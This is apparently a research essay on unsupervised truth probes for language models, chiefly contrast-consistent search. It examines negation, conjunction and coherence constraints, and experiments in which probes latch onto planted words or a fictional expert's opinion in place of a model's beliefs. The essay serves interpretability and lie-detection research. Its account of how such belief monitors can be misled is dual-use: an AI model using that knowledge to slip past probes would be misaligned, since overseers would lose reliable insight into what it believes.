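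Whether "every ticket will lose" misreports the model depends on what the probe is meant to measure. Someone with a threshold of 0.6 believes of each ticket that it will lose, so the second row describes her binary beliefs correctly. With a threshold of 0.9, she would believe neither that ticket 1 will lose nor that it will win. A probe that reported this with two zeros, as in the last row, would have the highest loss in the table.

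The consistency loss is therefore right for credences and truth values, but wrong for binary beliefs whenever a person has no view. The confidence loss is right only for truth values. Its penalty for a correct credence depends on the question. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.11 for a ticket in the three-ticket lottery and 0.0001 for a ticket in a 100-ticket lottery.

Unlike the CCS loss, strictly proper scoring rules encourage accurate credences. Economists use them as payment rules to encourage honest forecasts, but they can also be written as penalties. One such penalty is the squared difference between the reported credence that a ticket will lose and the outcome, which is 1 if the ticket loses and 0 if it wins. Someone with a credence of 2/3 that ticket 1 will lose expects a penalty of 0.22 if she reports 2/3 and 0.33 if she reports 1. The CCS loss instead gives the larger penalty to the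 report of 2/3. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it isn't a strictly proper scoring rule, and that training a probe with one would require labels, which CCS is designed to avoid.

For a linear probe, some of the damage is reversible. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, observe that only the size of the probe's weights affects its confidence. If the constant b is 0, dividing all the weights by the same number greater than 1 moves every output towards 0.5 without changing any answer or the order of the outputs. But CCS doesn't have the information needed to choose the right number. A rescaled probe's outputs would also match the model's credences only if they ranked statements in the same order.

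Fry and colleagues found that the exact form of the loss matters less than expected. They compared several ways of choosing a direction from the same contrast pairs, using activations from three models on five datasets. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.1%. Taking the direction along which the differences between the two halves vary most, without using probabilities, averaged 73.1%, and even randomly chosen directions averaged 63.9%. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS works because of the contrast pairs. If so, its success depends heavily on whether exactly one half of each pair is true and whether the model has a belief about which one.

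### When the model has no view

If a model has a credence of 0.5 that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, only the confidence loss penalizes that credence. The obvious remedy is to allow the probe a third answer. *Does It Know?* (2023) proposes uncertainty-detecting CCS, which uses unlabeled data to train a probe that classifies whether the model regards a text as true, false or uncertain. Discarding the answers that the probe marked as uncertain raised the accuracy of the remaining set across a range of models and tasks.

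To test the method, the paper introduces a dataset of true and falsified facts from news articles, each with a date. Researchers can use the dates to select events that happened after a model's training data ends, which the model cannot have read about. However, a model can be confident about an event it hasn't read about. For example, if its training data ends in May, it may be 95% confident that a bill with overwhelming support will pass in June.

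A probe with three answers can still obey a negation rule. If it classifies p as true, it should classify not-p as false, and if it is uncertain about p, it should be uncertain about not-p. Threshold belief obeys this rule, provided that disbelieving a statement means believing its negation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) applies a similar rule to a model's written answers about what follows from a set of premises. The procedure asks the model about a hypothesis and its negation, and accepts the answer if one is "true" and the other "false". If either is "unknown", a further prompt tells the model to keep that label only if a specific fact is missing. So two "unknown" answers trigger a second attempt even though they are consistent. This makes sense for logic puzzles, where a model may answer "unknown" too soon, but we have no reason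 to treat uncertainty about the stars as suspicious.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) reject the assumption that the probabilities of p and not-p add up to 1. On their definition, a statement is true for a model if the model's support for it reaches some threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and "neither" if both fall short. But this definition is compatible with the assumption they reject. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model has a credence of 0.5 in both p and not-p, the credences add up to 1 and p is "neither". The definition gives a good reason not to force every statement into "true" or "false", but it gives no reason to deny that the probabilities add up to 1.

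Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used invented names to write statements that the models could know nothing about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these sentences as one or the other, even with a procedure that allowed them to abstain. A probe trained with such statements as a third class did better. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which the researchers take as evidence that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically.

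This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each direction had to separate one class from both of the others. Excluding the invented cases could therefore have pulled both directions the same way, even if the model represented truth and falsehood as exact opposites. The probe may also have learned to recognize unfamiliar names, which would not help with the stars.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

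There is no such city as Staakess, so someone who knows all the facts might still hesitate to call either the sentence about it or its negation true. Ordinary sentences about groups can have the same problem. In *Neither True nor False* (2026), Nakshbandi, An and colleagues discuss a case in which five patients took a drug and three of them improved. "The patients improved" is not true, because two did not, and "the patients didn't improve" is not true, because three did. On a standard analysis, "the patients improved" is true if all of them improved, false if none did, and otherwise neither. "All the patients improved" has no such gap, so here it is false and its negation, "not all the patients improved", is true.

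The consistency loss itself is wrong for sentences like "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve", since neither is true if only some of the patients improved. If a model takes neither sentence to be true, a probe that correctly reported this would output 0 for both and have a consistency loss of 1. The problem remains when the model is uncertain. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 that all the patients improved, 0.2 that none did and 0.3 that only some did. Its credences that each sentence is true then add up to 0.7 rather than 1.

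Nakshbandi and colleagues tested whether models recognize such gaps, using 100 scenarios and seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to label sentences "true", "false" or "neither". The models were almost perfect on sentences with "all" and "not all". But on average they answered "neither" to both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" in 5% of the scenarios, and no model did so in more than 15%. The models labeled the negated sentence "false" in 84% of cases. Four of the seven most often called both sentences false.

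Explaining the rule in the prompt had mixed effects. One model recognized the gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, while another called both sentences false in 99%, up from 54%. The models were small, and the study looked at their answers rather than their activations, so it doesn't show what a probe would find. Still, a model can reject both halves of an apparent contrast pair because neither is true. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the pair with "all" and "not all".

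### What "no" has to mean

Burns and colleagues say that CCS technically needs only two mutually exclusive answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Mutually exclusive answers can't both be true, but the probe's two probabilities should add up to 1 only if one of the answers must be true. A lukewarm review may be neither positive nor negative. This causes little trouble when every review in the dataset has one of the two labels, but it could on reviews collected without labels, where CCS would be most useful.

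The word "no" can also be ambiguous. After "The shop is open", it denies the statement, but after "The shop is not open", it can express agreement ("No, it isn't") as easily as denial. If a contrast pair adds "Yes" and "No" to a negative sentence, both halves may mean that the shop is closed. Writing out the negation in full avoids the ambiguity, but then the probe has to work on sentences containing "not".

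### How probes handle negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann tested this in 2023 with their labeled probes for a 33-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on other subjects, without negations, were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun". On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 37% to 41% of the time. Since guessing would give about 50%, the probes must often have classified a negated sentence the same way as the original. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 labeled negations about companies. This raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

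Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes failed in a different way. Trained on sentences paired with their written-out negations, they did little better than guessing despite very low losses (0.003 to 0.013). At the model's last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although only about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect "not", a difference between the halves that normalisation should have removed but did not. Such a probe gives opposite, confident values to every statement and its negation, so it meets the CCS constraint almost perfectly regardless of their content.

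Later studies found that the failure of labeled probes depends on the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They scored each probe by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes did no better than guessing on any topic for Llama-2-7B, but they did better on four topics for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to weaker models rather than to the probes. However, they count any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard for a lie detector.

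In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 4, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other sentences of that kind. But from layers 4 to 10, the probes' scores on negated sentences were close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early probes may have been detecting that "Paris" and "France" go together, which they do in both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

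Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between true and false sentences lies along a direction that flips with negation and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction that doesn't flip accounted for more. Bao and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, so their mixed results may partly reflect the choice of layer. Layer choice cannot explain the results of Levinstein and Herrmann, who used the last layer and two others close to it. Their model was older, which fits Bao and colleagues' explanation.

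### Polarity-aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* uses negation to check CCS probes after training. Each item has a "safe" statement, such as "Feminists advocate equality", and a "harmful" counterpart. Adding "Yes" and "No" to each gives four texts. The researchers train an ordinary CCS probe on the pairs of "Yes" and "No" endings and compare its outputs for the safe statement (s) with those for the harmful one (h).

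One of their measures, polar consistency, is based on the idea that accepting the safe statement should get about the same value as rejecting the harmful one:

½[(p(s, yes) − p(h, no))² + (p(s, no) − p(h, yes))²]

The result is negative if the "Yes" endings favour one statement and the "No" endings favour the other. Values near 0 are good. The other measure, the contradiction index, is higher when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

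p(s, yes) × p(h, yes) + p(s, no) × p(h, no)

Suppose the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". Polar consistency is then about 0.001 and the contradiction index is 0.17.

The study covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset of 1,250 statements paired each statement with its negation. The word "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that only detected "not" could not reliably tell them apart. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, while rewording the pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were therefore responding to what "not" means, at least in layers where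 they were reasonably accurate, since the analysis excluded results with an accuracy below 62.5%. Probes reached 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in the larger models, compared with 1.6% in the smaller ones.

Some pairs in a second dataset are not strict negations. Someone who thinks feminists disagree among themselves could reject both "Feminists advocate equality" and "Feminists are not interested in equality, they hate men". Such a pair can therefore have a high contradiction index without any actual contradiction.

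The index can also be high for exact negations, because it penalizes uncertainty in much the same way as the confidence loss. If a probe correctly reported credences of 2/3 and 1/3 about a ticket in the three-ticket lottery, polar consistency would be a perfect 0, but the contradiction index would be 0.44. For the larger models, the median index in layers where the probe was at least 75% accurate was 0.41, which coherent credences of 0.71 and 0.29 would also produce.

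In this study, a probe is accurate if it separates safe statements from harmful ones. It could do that by detecting which statements people would find offensive, whether or not the model believes them. Adding "not" to a statement also changes how offensive people would find it.

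## Conjunction and joint consistency as constraints on a probe

The negation constraint in contrast-consistent search (CCS) cannot distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects falsehood. If a probe satisfies the constraint, subtracting each of its outputs from 1 gives another probe that satisfies it equally well, however many contrast pairs there are. For a linear probe, reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant b has this effect.

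Experimenters usually use labels to choose between the probe's two orientations, keeping the more accurate one. This slightly inflates CCS's measured accuracy, since even a probe that guesses at random will score above 50% on average if the experimenter keeps its better orientation. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) instead adds a pretraining step for the probe to determine the orientation, while conjunctions can determine it by logic alone.

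### How a conjunction tells truth from falsehood

A conjunction is true only if both parts are true, but it is false if either part is false. A falsehood probe should therefore respond to "and" the way a truth probe responds to "or". Burns and colleagues proposed using this difference to identify, without labels, which of two groups of statements is the true one. Their method also works with "or", since a disjunction of two statements from opposite groups must be true. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) similarly used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

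Burns and colleagues' method requires a probe that has already sorted statements into true and false. The weaker rule that a conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts also works for credences. In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, the correct credence that ticket 1 will lose is 2/3, and the correct credence that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is 1/3. The mirror image, which replaces each credence P with 1 − P, gives these statements 1/3 and 2/3, which breaks the rule. It breaks the rule whenever the model has some credence in "A but not B", because P(A and B) is then lower than P(A), so 1 − P(A and B) is higher than 1 − P(A).

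This argument relies on the weak rule, not on conjunction closure. The rule is an instance of single-premise closure, which holds for truth, credence and threshold belief, so even someone who accepts Kyburg's view of the lottery can use it. Models also seem to follow the rule fairly well when they state probabilities. In English-language tests, *OptimismBench* (2026) reports no violations for three of five models, a 5% violation rate for Haiku 4.5 and a 10% rate for Mistral Large. Since some violations are likely, an experimenter should compare many conjunctions with their parts and keep the orientation with fewer violations.

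CCS normalises each group of texts separately, which could conflict with a conjunction constraint. If conjunctions formed their own group, a linear probe's average score before the sigmoid would equal its bias b for both conjunctions and simple statements, but conjunctions should score lower on average. The experimenter would have to normalise both kinds of statement together, and the probe could then learn to detect the word "and".

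### Three constraints on a lottery

The probe's training loss could also include conjunctions, and the form of the constraint would then matter a great deal. The following comparison is derived from the rules of the lottery, not from an experiment.

Closure of yes-or-no labels requires a probe to label "A and B" true exactly when it labels both A and B true. Suppose a lottery has three tickets and exactly one winner, and the model gives each ticket a two-thirds credence of losing. If the probe labels each ticket a loser, closure requires it to label "all three will lose" true, which contradicts the rules. A probe that must label every statement true or false therefore has to pick a winner. A probe that may abstain can avoid this only by labeling at most one ticket a loser, because two losers identify the winner. But the model's credences are the same for every ticket, so the probe could single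 one out only by using something irrelevant, such as the ticket's number. If it abstained on all three, it would misreport a model that believes every statement to which it gives a credence of at least 0.6.

A second proposal is the product loss,

[p(A and B) − p(A)p(B)]²

This loss is zero when the conjunction's value is the product of its parts' values. This rule is correct for truth values, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 0 = 0, and for credences in independent statements. Statements that different lottery tickets will lose are not independent. For two of the three tickets, the product is 4/9, but the correct credence that both will lose is 1/3. With 100 tickets, the error for any two is negligible (0.9801 instead of 0.98), but it grows as more tickets are included. For all 100, the product is 0.37, but the correct credence that they will all lose is 0.

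The product loss also pushes values towards 0 and 1. "A and A" means the same as A, so its value should be p(A), but the loss penalizes any value other than p(A) squared. The two are equal only when p(A) is 0 or 1. Statements that nearly repeat each other would have a similar effect, so the product loss partly brings back the problem with CCS's confidence loss.

The laws of probability provide constraints that don't assume independence. The value of a conjunction must lie between p(A) + p(B) − 1 and the smaller of p(A) and p(B). It must also satisfy additivity:

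p(A and B) + p(A and not-B) = p(A)

In the three-ticket lottery, the credence that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is 1/3, and so is the credence that ticket 1 will lose and ticket 2 will win. They add up to 2/3, the credence that ticket 1 will lose.

| Constraint | "Tickets 1 and 2 will lose" (three tickets) | "All 100 tickets will lose" | Accepts the correct credences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of yes-or-no labels | True, if the probe calls both losers | True, if the probe calls each a loser | No |
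| Product loss | 4/9 | 0.37 | No |
| Probability limits | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 0.99 | Yes |
| Additivity | 1/3, if "1 will lose and 2 will win" gets 1/3 | 0, if "1 to 99 will lose and 100 will win" gets 0.01 | Yes |
| Correct credence | 1/3 | 0 | |

The limits can be too loose to be useful. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI systems with several components that may each fail. If four components each work 75% of the time, the lower limit on the probability that all four work is 0, as in a lottery with four tickets. Assuming independence gives 0.32, which may be too optimistic. Its solution is to measure how often the components succeed together. The equivalent for a probe is to read the conjunction's value directly rather than infer it from the parts.

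Additivity alone doesn't guarantee the right answer either. A probe could assign 4/9 to "tickets 1 and 2 will lose" and 2/9 to "ticket 1 will lose and ticket 2 will win" and still satisfy additivity. Those values would be correct if the tickets were independent. To exclude them, the experimenter has to add the constraint that ticket 2 can win only if ticket 1 loses. "Ticket 1 will lose and ticket 2 will win" must then have the same probability as "ticket 2 will win", which is 1/3.

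### Joint consistency without conjunctions

When the experimenter knows that exactly one of several statements is true, a loss can use that fact without any compound sentences. For the three-ticket lottery, one such loss is

[p(1 will win) + p(2 will win) + p(3 will win) − 1]²

The correct credences have a loss of 0. The answer "every ticket will lose", which satisfies CCS, has a loss of 1. Naming one winner also has a loss of 0, so this constraint allows a probe to be confident but doesn't require it.

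Checks on small sets of statements cannot replace such a loss. Suppose a probe gives each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery with one winner a value of 0.995 for losing. The values for winning add up to 0.5 instead of 1. But any 99 of these values are coherent, because the remaining ticket could have a 50.5% chance of winning, so only a check on all 100 reveals the error. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains that checking all sets of statements up to a fixed size takes a manageable amount of computation, but checking whether a whole collection of credences is coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

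### Coherent answers that carry no information

If conjunctions could stop a probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, CCS might work without its confidence loss. In an online discussion, Burns agreed that the confidence loss "doesn't seem like quite what we want". He at first doubted that conjunctions and disjunctions could replace it, but then decided the idea had a reasonable chance of working.

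Additivity excludes a probe that always answers 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5, but it allows one that gives 0.5 to every simple statement and 0.25 to every conjunction of two. Someone who treated every statement as a separate coin toss would have these credences. The probe would need to recognize "and" but nothing else about a sentence. Constraints that relate the content of different statements can exclude it, but the experimenter has to know how the statements are related. For example, the experimenter might know that exactly one of three tickets will win.

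Dragonevskiy's experiments suggest that this danger is real, although he trained language models rather than probes. His method penalizes a model when a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from its credences. It cut the profits available from negations to about a hundredth of their original level, but half the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term solved this, but measuring calibration requires some of the labels that CCS was meant to avoid. In a 7-billion-parameter model, near-perfect coherence came with near-total confidence on most items, which Dragonevskiy counts partly as a failure.

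### What researchers have trained so far

No published experiment appears to have trained a probe to obey the probability limits, or additivity, for conjunctions. The closest method is in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), where Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a network to compress a model's activations into ten numbers and reconstruct the activations from them. They also required that reversing the sign of the first number turn the activation for an event, such as rolling a 5, into the activation for its complement, rolling anything else. The first number can then serve as a measure of the event's probability, although training used no probabilities.

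On 480 new questions about dice, the probabilities that Gemma 2 9B stated for an event and its complement had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. For the recovered probabilities, the difference was 0.04. This success is modest, because dividing the two stated probabilities by their sum reduced the error to 0.002, and the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones. The method also seems unable to distinguish an event's probability from its complement's, since a network that stored the complement's probability in the first number would fit equally well. For conjunctions, Zhu and colleagues suggest enforcing P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which, unlike the product loss, is correct whether or not A and B are independent.

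A related idea is to train the model itself to be consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes Scientist AI, a proposal by the organisation LawZero for a predictor whose training would penalize inconsistencies among its probabilities. These probabilities should obey the law of total probability, under which the probability of A is the sum of the probabilities that A is true together with each possible case. Additivity is the simplest version, with B and not-B as the cases. Current frontier models receive no such training.

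### Tests on compound sentences

An informal experiment tested ordinary CCS on compound sentences with Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Each compound sentence joined two answers to the same question with "and" or "or", and adding "true" or "false" to the sentence gave the contrast pair. The table gives average accuracies.

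| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | Simple answers | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Simple answers | Conjunctions | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Simple answers | Disjunctions | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| Conjunctions | Conjunctions | 61.7% | 75.2% |
| Disjunctions | Disjunctions | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| Nothing (random probes) | Conjunctions | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Conjunctions, with labels | Conjunctions | 97.4% | 97.2% |

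The probes trained with labels show that the activations contained nearly all the information needed, and CCS missed much of it. On Llama 2, probes trained on conjunctions did worse on them than probes trained without them. The probes trained on conjunctions also got right only about a third of the questions that the simple probes got completely right, compared with 78% on Llama 3. Disjunctions may have been harder because "or" can mean either "at least one" or "exactly one".

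This experiment did not test a conjunction constraint, because the probes treated each compound sentence as a separate yes-or-no question and nothing in the loss compared it with its parts. The product loss was a suggestion for later work. The accuracies also do not show how often a conjunction got a higher value than one of its parts.

Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B using labeled simple statements about six topics, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of those statements. All four did better than guessing on every topic. On three topics (animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations), they did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

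A probe could score perfectly on this test without distinguishing "and" from "or". Bao and colleagues measured the chance that a true sentence gets a higher value than a false one, separately for conjunctions and disjunctions. A probe that ignored the connective and counted true parts would rank both perfectly, because a true conjunction has two true parts and a false one has fewer, while a true disjunction has at least one and a false one has none. But if it gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for zero, one or two true parts, it would break the weak rule by giving 0.5 to a conjunction with one true part and 0 to the false part alone. A better test would compare each conjunction directly with its parts and with the disjunction of the same parts.

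### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) makes labels fit together by a different route. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced it to train models without human labels. It reads next-token probabilities instead of activations, and it searches for a whole set of labels at once. The score for a set of labels is

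U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate mutual predictability, ICM shows the model all the labels except one and records the logarithm of the probability it gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. The second part counts pairs of labels that contradict each other.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the labels.

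They tested ICM on GSM8K (whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct), TruthfulQA, and Alpaca (which of two replies is more helpful and harmless). The CCS figures below use the best layer and the better orientation.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced) |

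The comparison with CCS isn't entirely fair, because ICM changes the whole model while CCS trains only a small probe. But another test suggests that ICM's labels reflect something about the model. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompting the model with these labels worked substantially worse than prompting it with ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the mistakes, are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

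### What the consistency check contributes

ICM uses simple logical rules. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two different answers to a question cannot both be true. For Alpaca, two replies cannot each be better than the other. These rules require only pairwise consistency, which the lottery paradox gives no reason to reject. But the first rule is doubtful for some TruthfulQA questions, such as "What are some cities that get less rainfall than Boston?", which has many correct answers.

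Removing the logical rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search without them almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most, and that the consistency check mainly makes such collapses less likely. The check doesn't exclude all of them, because labeling every answer false would satisfy the rule that two different answers cannot both be true.

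For the same reason, the check allows the labels "ticket 1 will not win", "ticket 2 will not win" and "ticket 3 will not win" in a three-ticket lottery. Mutual predictability rules out this combination, at least for an ideal model that knows the rules and treats the other labels as facts. If tickets 1 and 2 will not win, ticket 3 must, so the model would give the third label a probability of 0. Its logarithm is minus infinity, the worst possible score. If the labels imply exactly one winner, each label follows from the others and the score is 0, the best possible. The statistical part of ICM therefore imposes joint consistency and also requires the labels to imply a winner.

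It would also ignore the odds. If ticket 1 had a 90% chance of winning and the other two had 5% each, labels naming ticket 2 as the winner would still score 0, because each would follow from the others. The actual search is less likely to make this mistake, because it assigns its first labels when there are few others to support them.

### Coherence as the most probable story

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the order of the answers doesn't affect this sum, which equals the log probability that all the answers are true. This holds only approximately for real language models.

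Coherence conditions each answer only on the earlier ones, unlike ICM's mutual predictability, which conditions each answer on all the others. Coherence therefore takes the odds into account. In the uneven lottery, labels that name ticket 1 as the winner have a coherence of −0.15 (using base-2 logarithms), and labels that name ticket 2 have −4.3. In a fair lottery with three tickets, the coherence is −1.58 whichever ticket the labels name, so maximizing coherence still requires an arbitrary choice.

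The preface case shows more clearly that choosing the most coherent set of labels differs from reading off beliefs. For the book with 300 independent claims, the most coherent set labels every claim true, because no other complete labeling is as probable. Lin and Kelly's rule gave the same result. An ideal model that also labeled the preface's statement that the book contains an error would therefore label it false, even though its credence in that statement is 0.951.

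Qiu and colleagues' own example shows that the most coherent answers can be less accurate individually. In a simplified population, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. Thirty-five percent use mustard on burgers and 35% use ketchup on fries, but only 17.5% do both. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both foods, with a probability of 0.3, but answering mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries would get more questions right on average.

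Their main theorem explains why coherence may still improve accuracy when a few correct labels are available. Many sets of answers will fit those labels, and choosing among them by fit alone risks picking one that fails on new questions. A standard remedy is to penalize answers that take many bits to describe. This number of bits is the negative of coherence, rounded up, so coherent answers have short descriptions. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best such penalty, judged by a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, uses the probabilities closest to those that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model provides the best available approximation to those probabilities.

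They caution that a method that maximizes a lower bound on accuracy may not maximize accuracy itself, and that the best method in the worst case may not be the best in typical cases. They did not compare coherence with other penalties. They also offer only a heuristic argument for their conjecture that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to the theorem's procedure when a method, such as ICM, uses no labels for the task at hand.

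Their experiments are small. In one, a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged honest and deliberately deceptive maths solutions written by GPT-5. The deceptive solutions scored higher when each was judged by its probability alone, but the honest ones scored higher when judged by how much related solutions supported one another. In another, a model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its other answers. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, and its accuracy on separate problems rose from about 30% to 40%. Early trials were unstable and sometimes collapsed. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the model had settled on answers that were highly coherent but often wrong, and they reduced the problem by mixing in answers that the model gave without seeing its revised ones.

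## Why a consistent feature need not be a belief

A constraint on a probe can rule out the feature that carries a model's beliefs. Conjunction closure does this if the model reasonably believes of each lottery ticket that it will lose, but not that every ticket will lose. A constraint can also admit a feature that has nothing to do with belief. Relaxing a constraint to fix the first problem makes the second one worse, because more features satisfy a weaker constraint.

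### Two theorems about the CCS loss

The case for contrast-consistent search (CCS) assumes that few features inside a language model other than truth would achieve a low CCS loss. But Farquhar and colleagues proved in their first theorem that any yes-or-no property of questions yields a probe with zero loss, so the loss itself gives no reason to assume this.

Take the property of containing the letter "z". Let h be 1 for a question that contains a "z" and 0 for one that doesn't, and define a probe by

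p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the confidence loss, min{h, 1 − h}², is 0 too. The probe's answer is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which is h. It therefore answers "yes" to "Are zebras mammals?" and "no" to "Are cats mammals?", and no probe can have a lower loss. The proof does not depend on the letter "z", so it works for every other property.

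The second theorem starts from any existing probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the construction subtracts both of its outputs from 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum is still 0.1 away from 1, and the most extreme output is still 0.1 away from 0 or 1, so the loss stays the same if it uses the symmetrical version of the confidence term. The symmetry between truth and falsehood only reverses all of a probe's answers at once, but this construction can reverse each answer separately, so all 2ⁿ sets of answers to n questions are available at the same loss.

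Both theorems allow the probe to be any function of the question. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and the theorems do not show that such a probe could detect the letter "z", or that training would find one that does. In an online post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge and few other things, and that the burden of proof should be on those who claim it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the loss alone identifies beliefs, but only experiments can settle what linear probes find in practice.

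### Experiments with planted features

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each contrast pair contained two copies of a film review, one followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" and the other by a statement that it was "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to both copies in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both copies in the rest.

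They compared CCS with two standard methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between the two halves vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters. All three methods identified the sentiment well without the added words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50% with them. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did the same, some of them perfectly.

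In the discussion below the post, one of its authors explained that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the label. A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because both halves of a pair end in the same word and would get the same value. For example, suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the second is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and the third is the product of the first two.

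| Text ends in | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative, Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive, Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative, Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

Normalisation removes the first number but leaves the third, which has opposite signs in the two halves of every pair. A linear probe that reads only the third number therefore satisfies CCS. It classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative.

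Laurito and colleagues give a similar explanation and propose a remedy. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and normalise each cluster separately. In the example, the "Banana" and "Shed" pairs form two clusters, with averages of (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Normalising within each cluster sets all three numbers to 0, so only other differences remain, such as whether the label fits the review. On Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained with labels.

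The remedy works only if the distraction affects the average of a pair. Truth cancels out in that average because one half of the pair is true and the other is false, so the clustering leaves it intact. But "true according to Alice" cancels out for the same reason, so the clustering would leave that intact too.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distraction. They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and added her opinion of the review to each prompt, choosing at random whether it was positive or negative. The probes trained without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar effect.

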